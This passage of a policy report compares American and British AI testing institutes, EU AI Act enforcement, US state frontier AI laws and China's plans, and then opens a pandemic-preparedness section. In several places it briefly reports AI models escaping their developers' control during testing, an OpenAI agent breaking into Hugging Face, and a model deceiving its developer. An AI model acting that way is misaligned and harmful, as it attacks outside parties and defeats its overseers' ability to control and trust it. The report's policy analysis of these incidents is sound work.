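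The effect of public scores is the hardest feature to judge. Wang and colleagues published their scores two years after the first companies signed, too late to have influenced the behaviour they measured. Stanford's tracker ran while agencies were working, but the White House was also pressing the agencies then, so the tracker's effect is hard to separate from that pressure.

The accord may provide a slightly better comparison, because the same six companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing the audits. If deadlines affect whether companies follow through, most of the six should have an auditor by early January, and the first findings should take much longer to appear. Even that result would not show whether the audits were slow because they had no deadline or because frontier models are difficult to audit.

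## The American and British AI testing institutes compared

A government that wants to judge the work of developers and their auditors needs staff who can test frontier models. The United States and Britain each announced an AI Safety Institute for this purpose at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The two did much the same job, and neither had its own legislation or any power over developers. Three years later, the British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, although most of the leading developers are American.

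The two institutes are useful to compare because both countries changed their governing party within fifteen months of the summit, though two cases can't prove what makes such an institute last.

### The American centre under two presidents

The Biden administration placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate. The institute relied on NIST's general powers, so revoking Biden's executive order did not abolish it. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. The administration asked for about $50 million for the next year but did not get it.

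| Year | Name and head | Money | Main published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, announced in November | No appropriation of its own | None |
| 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly, director from February | Up to $10 million | Draft guidance on misuse; joint tests with Britain of Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| 2025 | Kelly left in February; Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June | Congress extended the 2024 level | Evaluation of China's DeepSeek models |
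| 2026 | Collin Burns for four days, Chris Fall until July, then Arvind Raman as acting director; a third name in the autumn | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May; joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain in July |

The American institute tested models and wrote guidance but had no enforcement powers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release.

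The new administration kept this work but described it differently. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the 2025 renaming as a switch to a "pro-innovation, pro-science" body. The renamed centre would still evaluate what American and foreign AI systems can do and look for weaknesses in them. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added the political task of checking Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

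On this evidence, the change of president affected the centre's name and emphasis more than its daily work. Nor does it explain the small budget, which Congress had set under Biden. But inflation reduces what $10 million can buy each year, so a flat budget will slowly shrink the centre even if nobody attacks it.

### The troubles of 2026

The centre lost two directors in four months. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him in April with Chris Fall. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

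Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). By early November there was still no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was doing both jobs.

The halt to public reports probably did more damage. In June the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In a letter that month, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports help researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

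Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Trump's order of 2 June had just told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. But in August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the centre had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Security does not explain that change, because those findings would not help attackers.

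Despite the halt, the centre and the British institute published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The publication suggests that the centre's staff could still do publishable work, and that working with a foreign partner may have helped them publish it.

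In October the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The reported reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months before, so the move formalised, or tried to formalise, an existing arrangement. In November two former officials still described the reporting line as informal.

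### The House bill

A statute would make it harder for the White House to redirect the centre this way. The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year.

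Committee members added duties more easily than resources. They told the centre to develop standards for AI agents and to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research themselves. Besides the $100 million amendment, Obernolte withdrew one that would have removed a cap on hiring technical experts, and the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren withdrew one on appropriations and the repayment of loans.

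According to both the committee's record and Roll Call, Obernolte formally offered the $100 million amendment, but Transformer's sources said that attempts to raise the figure were blocked before anyone formally introduced them. They said the obstacle was a procedural rule that a bill may not authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Both accounts could be partly right, since Obernolte may have offered an amendment to make a point, knowing that it could not pass. If the ceiling was the real obstacle, uncertainty about the right number was only part of the reason the figure wasn't raised, and the appropriators will have to raise the ceiling before the centre can grow much.

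Even $20 million would be only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the money would let the American centre do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The larger gain would be stability, because someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at a developer has good reason to ask whether the centre will exist in three years.

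The bill also asks for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. The draft Great American AI Act, a wider proposal by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further by having the centre certify independent bodies to audit the largest developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Transformer gave the draft little chance in this Congress because it would also override many state laws.

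There was no sign of a floor vote on H.R. 9363 by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill dies and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The 29–0 committee vote shows that no one on the committee objects to the centre, but not that they want it enough to spend floor time on it.

### A committee with a statute and a task force without one

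In December 2025, Congress ordered preparation for very advanced AI as part of the annual defence policy act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold call the act one of the few "must-pass" bills each year, so it often carries measures that could not get a vote alone. Section 1535, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the committee would consist of top Pentagon officials. They are to develop policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and for reducing its risks.

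Eight months after the deadline, there seems to be no public record that the committee exists. It may have met in private, as Pentagon committees often do, and its report to Congress is not due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to say that it failed to deliver. But a statute, a deadline and a named owner have so far produced nothing the public can see, which is weak evidence against the idea that those three features are enough.

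The Super Intelligence Force was set up without a statute and started much faster. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and it began work eleven days later. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes its job as bringing together the government's own efforts and its dealings with industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of AI policy across the government. By early December the force had obtained dates from the six companies that signed the September accord.

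Presidential interest probably explains the difference. The force reports to people whom Trump had just chosen and who had to respond to a summer of hacking incidents, while the steering committee was one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in a very long act. But the force coordinates agencies and, as far as is known, has no testing staff of its own, so it has to ask a body like the centre to find out whether a model is dangerous.

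### The British institute

In April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, Britain's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, so it already had staff and computers when the American institute had only been announced.

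| Year | Name and head | Money | Main published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A taskforce from April, the AI Safety Institute from November; Ian Hogarth as chair | £100 million to start | Progress reports on the new team |
| 2024 | Oliver Ilott as director | The new government kept the funding | First test results; free software for testing models; joint tests with the United States |
| 2025 | AI Security Institute from February; an interim director from September | £240 million over several years | A report on trends in frontier AI |
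| 2026 | No change of name | About eight times the American appropriation | Findings in developers' own safety documents; joint assessment of Kimi K3 |

The British institute gets its money from its department's multi-year budget, and the £240 million came from the June 2025 spending review. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the current British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer included the American loan, for a total of $15 million, and put the British budget at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. The two ratios are fairly close once both include the loan. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

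The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the British institute, although it cut computing projects within weeks of taking office. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and told it to concentrate on crime and national security and leave bias and free speech to others. The American centre dropped "Safety" from its own name less than four months later. Outsiders can learn little about either body's capacity from these name changes.

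The British institute has no more legal protection than its American counterpart. It also depends on developers for access to their models, which British law does not require them to give. Leaders of several companies agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had still not allowed it. Access improved later that year, when Anthropic and OpenAI let both institutes test new models.

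### The British bill that never arrived

Labour promised to fix this in its 2024 manifesto, which proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, the government said it would look for the right way to impose them. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described a short bill that would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute independent of ministers.

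Early in 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly because they did not want to get out of step with the Trump administration. That summer they talked of a larger bill that would also settle a dispute between publishers and technology companies over the use of copyrighted work in AI. This delayed the safety provisions further, although the dispute had nothing to do with them. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

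A government can introduce a bill that was not in the King's Speech, but it seldom gives such a bill priority. So a proposal that began as a few clauses on testing, with most of the substance already agreed to by the companies, came no closer to becoming law in two years. Leicht's advice to put the institutes into law while few people objected seems sound in this case, because the small bill would very likely have passed in 2024.

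### What Britain offered in October 2026

The summer's incidents renewed attention to the subject. On 12 October, the same day as the report about officials moving to the White House, the British government announced a set of measures on AI risk. The most concrete was an extension of two pilots that use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. The pilots had already helped identify and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses.

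Other parts of the announcement are plans to make plans. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the government will:

- explore how companies and public services could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it;
- examine whether that bill can protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that escape human control;
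- work out, with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, how to respond to incidents involving AI agents;
- give more support to methods for checking developers' claims about their systems, with details "in the coming months".

None of these has a firm date. Near-miss reporting is still a good idea, because officials can learn a great deal from an agent that almost escaped, without anyone being hurt. The government also recognised that an incident with AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it normally plans for. But the cyber bill is about essential services, so a hospital might have to report that an agent had broken into its systems, while the developer would still have no duty to show the institute its next model.

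*Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the government's approach. Ministers normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a response is due around mid-January 2027. The committee can only make recommendations, so the report's effect depends on what the government does about the gaps.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan explained why the government was not relying on a British law. He argued that no country can deal with these risks alone, because developers release increasingly capable models openly and anyone can download them across a border. Britain will therefore make AI a central subject of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Narayan also promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said the government would look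 to scientific expertise and institutions as well as law.

The minister's argument about borders is right about open models, because no act of Parliament would stop someone in Manchester from downloading Kimi K3. It is much less convincing for closed models, which a few companies sell to British customers, because Britain could require those companies to allow testing. The European Union has already put duties on them. A better reason for caution is that Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked the terms could delay a product there or cooperate less.

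Narayan's historical example also supports legislation more than the speech suggested. Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it appointed four inspectors. Narayan used this to argue that laws need expert institutions, but the 1833 act also gave the inspectors the right to enter any factory and to make rules for it. The AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts but no right of entry.

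### What money does without powers

The British institute's funding has produced findings that developers use. Transformer looked at the safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The documents listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. Developers cooperate with the institute partly because they would rather learn about a flaw from a friendly government than from a criminal.

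The comparison may be a little unfair to the American centre, because the documents cover only what the companies chose to publish, and the centre was under pressure at about that time to keep its results quiet. Still, the British institute has three times the staff, so it should find more, and nobody seems to dispute that it does.

Expertise has also given the institute some influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But it cannot stop a release. Narayan could only ask developers who could not control the risks adequately to "not release the system". Voluntary access is likely to be least useful when a company most wants to keep a problem to itself, such as a model that escaped its developer's control.

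### What a mandate does without money

The American centre manages agreements with developers, tests American and foreign models, and is supposed to coordinate other agencies on AI risks. These tasks come from administrations and are not written into law. The centre has about $15 million this year to do them, a third of it borrowed.

Some of the centre's work is good, and Transformer says it is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But in 2026 the government made its biggest decisions about frontier models with little help from them. It used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Even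 so, the outcome seems to have depended mainly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

The American government had a power to block models that the British one lacks, and it was formally exercised by the Commerce Department, which also contains the centre. The people who understood the models still had little effect on the people who could block them, even though both groups were in the same department. A larger budget would produce more tests without requiring anyone to read the results.

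If a government could have only money or legal powers for AI testing, money would probably be the better choice. A legislature can pass an emergency power in days if someone has drafted it, but a team that knows how to test frontier models takes years to build. Britain could add powers to its existing institute more easily than the United States, which has the powers, could quickly build an institute of that size. But British ministers may come to regard a well-funded institute as a substitute for the law they promised, and the record since 2024 gives some reason to worry about that.

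### Why they grew apart

**A change of party** only partly explains the difference. The American centre was already short of money under Biden, who founded it, while the British institute kept its funding when Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had founded it. Party does help to explain 2026. Biden's institute was associated with an executive order that Trump had campaigned against, whereas Labour had criticised the Conservatives for doing too little on AI and so had no reason to undo their institute. It is also hard to imagine a British government dismissing a director in four days because of a former employer.

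**Location in government** may matter less than who decides the budget. Some members of Congress have considered moving the American centre to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which may conflict with safety. But the British institute also grew up in a department that promoted the technology industry. A British prime minister who cared about the subject could direct £100 million to a taskforce within months, whereas an American president who also cared about it had to ask Congress, which gave the institute a fifth of what he wanted.

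**Recruitment** is partly an effect of the other causes. Both bodies have attracted people who could earn much more at a developer, so the American institute's problem is the number of its staff, not their quality. The House bill's cap on technical experts would keep that number small, and the treatment of Burns gave other researchers at Anthropic a reason not to apply. Almost everyone who has built frontier models has worked for one of a handful of companies, so a government that rejects people for having worked at a particular company has few candidates left.

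**The size of the industry** could help or hurt a testing institute. American developers have more to lose from a strong testing body than British ones, and they have plenty of lobbyists. But OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, perhaps because it would rather deal with one competent federal body than with several states. Industry opposition therefore doesn't explain the centre's small budget well, though it may explain its lack of powers. British ministers could present their institute as the country's contribution to a technology it mostly does not produce, while American officials had no comparable reason to build one.

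The gap in testing capacity between the two countries may be smaller than the gap in their institutes' budgets. Other American agencies can also test models, above all the National Security Agency, and the June order gave them part of the job. Nobody outside government knows how much they spend on it. Britain's cyber agency does some of this work too, but the secret part of the American effort could easily be larger than the whole British institute. If so, the United States has more capacity than one would expect from its testing centre, though the extra capacity is mostly for hacking risks and outsiders can check hardly any of it.

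Budget procedure and the founders' personal interest explain the difference in the institutes' funding better than party politics does, but party politics and personality explain the turmoil of 2026. With only two countries to compare, these are judgements about which explanation best fits the timing of events.

### Whether being close to the White House helps

Critics of the new reporting line fear that White House staff will soften findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders expect the centre to become more prominent and perhaps get more money. The events of 2026 lend the defenders some support, since the centre was inside NIST, at a distance from the White House, and had little say when the government blocked Mythos. Britain's experience also suggests that access to the head of government is valuable. The British institute's first chair reported to the prime minister, and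 one of its leaders now advises the prime minister.

The British institute built close ties to political leaders while keeping its own budget, staff and freedom to publish. The American centre is building such ties after losing two directors and much of its public output. Kratsios and Cairncross were reportedly invited in April to help manage it, and publication stopped two months later. The timing does not prove that they caused the halt, but it makes it harder to believe that more of their attention will bring the reports back.

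The centre also hasn't received the promised money yet. Bullock expected that a frightening incident might suddenly make people want to strengthen it. Several such incidents happened over the summer, but in November its funding was still $10 million a year.

Closeness to the White House also has a drawback for a small organisation. If three of the centre's senior people move there, its results may get more attention, but it may have fewer people to produce them. White House advisers usually leave with the president they serve, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Unless Congress has established the centre in law by then, it could still report to the White House under the next president but no longer have the people there who made that useful.

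## Frontier AI laws and how they have held up

A law should survive a change in political priorities better than the American and British testing institutes, which have no statutes of their own. The European Union's AI Act has faced the hardest test of this so far. Legislators passed it in 2024, when worry about frontier AI was high, but most of its deadlines fell after governments had shifted their focus to economic growth. The duties on developers of frontier models took effect on time, but many of the Act's other rules did not.

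### Europe's timetable

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as manipulative AI | February 2025 | Began on time |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Began on time |
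| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Began on time |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The law postponing the AI Act's main high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two official reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the bodies that would supervise companies. The pressure to loosen rules went well beyond AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists ten such omnibus packages since February 2025, in fields from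 farming to chemicals.

The amending law softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the law also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of AI products whose maker developed the underlying model.

The rules for frontier models probably survived because they depended on fewer people. High-risk rules needed standards from industry committees and working authorities in 27 countries. The model rules needed only the Commission and a code of practice, which came out in July 2025, about two months late but just before the duties began. They also bind only a handful of developers, mostly American, while the high-risk rules affect many European firms that can complain to their own governments. Delaying the high-risk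 rules still weakens preparedness somewhat, because they cover AI that helps keep electricity and water supplies safe.

### Strong powers and a small office

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The code of practice explains how. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer sets tiers of risk according to what its models can do. At least one tier must be beyond any existing model, and the developer estimates when its models will reach that tier, which gives officials time to plan. The developer must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then prove some other way that they comply with the Act.

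Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model (with access to its source code if necessary), and order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

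The office that uses these powers is small. In early 2025 the German MEP Axel Voss said it had about 85 staff, with only about 30 working on the Act, and wanted more than 200. When enforcement began, its compliance unit and its unit for the most advanced models had a total of 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36.

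Reports conflict on when the office would get more staff. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, wrote in July that it was adding 38 people. Politis expected about 40 new posts in the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case most of the new staff had not yet arrived when the powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation from the non-profit Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

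Senior hiring has been slow too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford to the post, and a panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time. Unlike the British institute, the EU has a right of access to models, but it has far fewer people to exercise that right.

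### The first case

OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

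Its case may be weak, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and these models escaped during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption would be harder to claim if Europeans could already buy Sol, OpenAI's flagship and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

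Even a strong case would take time. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. At that pace, any fine for the 2026 incidents would come around the end of 2028. Voss has already complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Act provides information sooner than its other benefits. The Commission can fine a company that refuses a formal request, whereas a company can legally ignore a letter like the one Senator Hawley sent OpenAI, which asked similar questions. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the office now needs the means to check companies' answers, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. The office's safety unit has around 40 people, so it can't check many of those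 answers.

### How SB 1047 came back

In the United States, states rather than Congress have passed frontier AI laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their use was. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a bill from the same sponsor, and two other states followed with their own laws.

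| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan; ability to shut a model down; incident reports within 72 hours | Every year from 2026 |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protection for whistleblowers | Not required |
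| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Registration; published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Not required |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties for the largest developers | Every year from 2028 |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements that developers disclose their plans but dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state judge those plans. Many of the largest developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so the new law required little that they had not already agreed to do. But it made that promise a legal duty, and a developer that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty.

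New York narrowed its RAISE Act after passing it. The legislature's version covered developers that had spent $100 million on computing and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace the spending threshold with one of $500 million in annual revenue and to lower the fines, according to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Government Technology reported. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found the required frameworks identical to California's.

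New York built more capacity for enforcement. It created an office with the power to write rules inside its financial regulator. The office opened registration on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That left the unit about six weeks to prepare.

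Illinois later adopted the audit requirement that California had given up to get a law passed. The audits will start two years later than SB 1047 would have required and in a smaller state, but developers with customers across the country will find it hard to avoid Illinois. Illinois's law suggests that a stronger law can build on a modest one. California and New York both passed their laws in 2025, which shows that state legislatures can keep working on a subject while national leaders have lost interest.

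A serious weakness of these laws is their narrow definition of an incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York statute, under which losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model counts as catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion of damage. The incidents of summer 2026 injured nobody and did far less damage, so developers would probably not have had to report most of them. Both states' definitions also include a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. That might have covered OpenAI's incident, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own.

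Developers have to tell New York every three months about any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. That could give officials an early warning. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public will find it harder to judge what the state does with them.

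### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to block these laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters also failed to add a similar measure to that year's defence act. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

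The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 was milder. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would override state laws for only three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law. The campaign against state laws followed the same path as SB 1047, with a sweeping proposal failing and a narrower one taking its place. The newer version would at least give the public some federal oversight in exchange for overriding state laws.

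There is a good argument for a single national law, since a developer should not have to write a different safety plan for each of fifty states, but so far the states have mostly copied one another. New York's office can also accept compliance with a federal law in place of some of its own requirements, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cancelling state laws before Congress has passed a replacement would leave no binding duty to report. The Senate vote suggests that few politicians want to defend that outcome, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, have less reason than Republicans to help Trump cancel the laws.

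### China's plans and the evidence of their use

China's preparations for AI build on its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI.

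Most of the detailed documents on severe risk are voluntary. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten types and four severity levels and describe what a provider should do at each stage. A separate framework lists loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks. The binding rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to register public-facing models that could sway opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly address content and ordinary security, and recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risk.

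Chinese officials clearly use the registration system, and had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has also tested fifteen models that write code and rated two as high risk. But there seems to be no public record of China invoking its national emergency plan in response to an AI incident or holding a national exercise to prepare for one, though it may have done either in secret.

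A state without competitive elections has some advantages. No election interrupted Chinese planning in 2025, and China kept issuing planning documents while Washington was discarding its own. Long tenure may also help. If the yearly chance of disaster is 2%, a leader who expects to govern for fifteen years has about a 26% chance of facing one, compared with 8% for someone serving a four-year term. The longer-serving leader has more reason to prepare, but can also hide a failure more easily, which weakens the incentive.

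Attention probably rises and falls in China too, driven more by leaders' priorities than by voters. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, the year it began a national drive to spread AI through the economy. Enforcement can also come in bursts. In April 2025 the internet regulator announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and such campaigns tend to increase officials' effort only temporarily. China's written plans seem more stable than America's, but outsiders cannot tell whether its capacity to carry them out is also more stable.

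### Whether these laws will age badly

Critics often object that legislating early can lock in rules that soon stop making sense. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The revenue test would also exempt a new company with a powerful model and few customers from the heaviest duties.

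Defenders answer that some duties stay useful for longer than others. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer that must publish and follow its own safety plan can update the plan as its models change. California also requires its technology department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

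This answer is mostly right, but the technical thresholds have so far held up better than rules based on the assumption that danger begins when a company releases a model or when somebody gets hurt. The EU exempts testing before release, China's 2023 rules leave out models that the public cannot use, and the American states tie many incident reports to death or injury. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can attack outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Reporting requirements will hold up well only if they define incidents broadly enough to include near misses.

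Reviews can fix such mistakes, but they also give opponents another chance to weaken a law. When the EU reopened the AI Act to deal with late standards, it postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more. An agency that can adjust definitions on its own avoids some of that risk, though companies will lobby the agency instead. New York's new office may have this power.

### Tests still to come

The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but its incident reports are confidential. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish yearly summaries without naming companies, which should give outsiders a first indication of whether developers are reporting anything. In Europe, the Commission has yet to show that it can order changes to a frontier model and defend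 the order in court. People outside China's government could judge its emergency plan only after a real AI incident or an exercise that officials describe in public.

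## Pandemic preparedness before and after each outbreak

Frontier AI laws are too new to show what happens to preparedness after years of low interest, but pandemic preparedness has a twenty-five-year record. That record partly fits the cycle of "panic and neglect" that people in the field often describe, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. American budgets do show huge emergency sums followed by long declines in funding, but some programmes continued after the alarm that created them had faded, and a few did very well.

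### Grants to states and hospitals

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress passed a bioterrorism law almost unanimously the next year. Since then, two federal grants have paid for much of the state and local preparation. The larger pays for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency exercises at health departments in every state and some cities and territories. The other helps hospitals prepare for a sudden rush of patients.

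The longest budget series come from Trust for America's Health, a non-profit that campaigns for more public health spending. *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020) gives the early peaks and the 2020 figures. The 2009 figure comes from DomPrep and the 2015 figures from Homeland Security Today, both trade publications. The 2025 figures come from two Trust for America's Health budget briefs, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) and its companion on hospitals. Sources differ slightly on the early years. The adjusted columns account for inflation using consumer prices.

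| Fiscal year | Outbreak or attack | State grants | In 2025 dollars | Hospital grants | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
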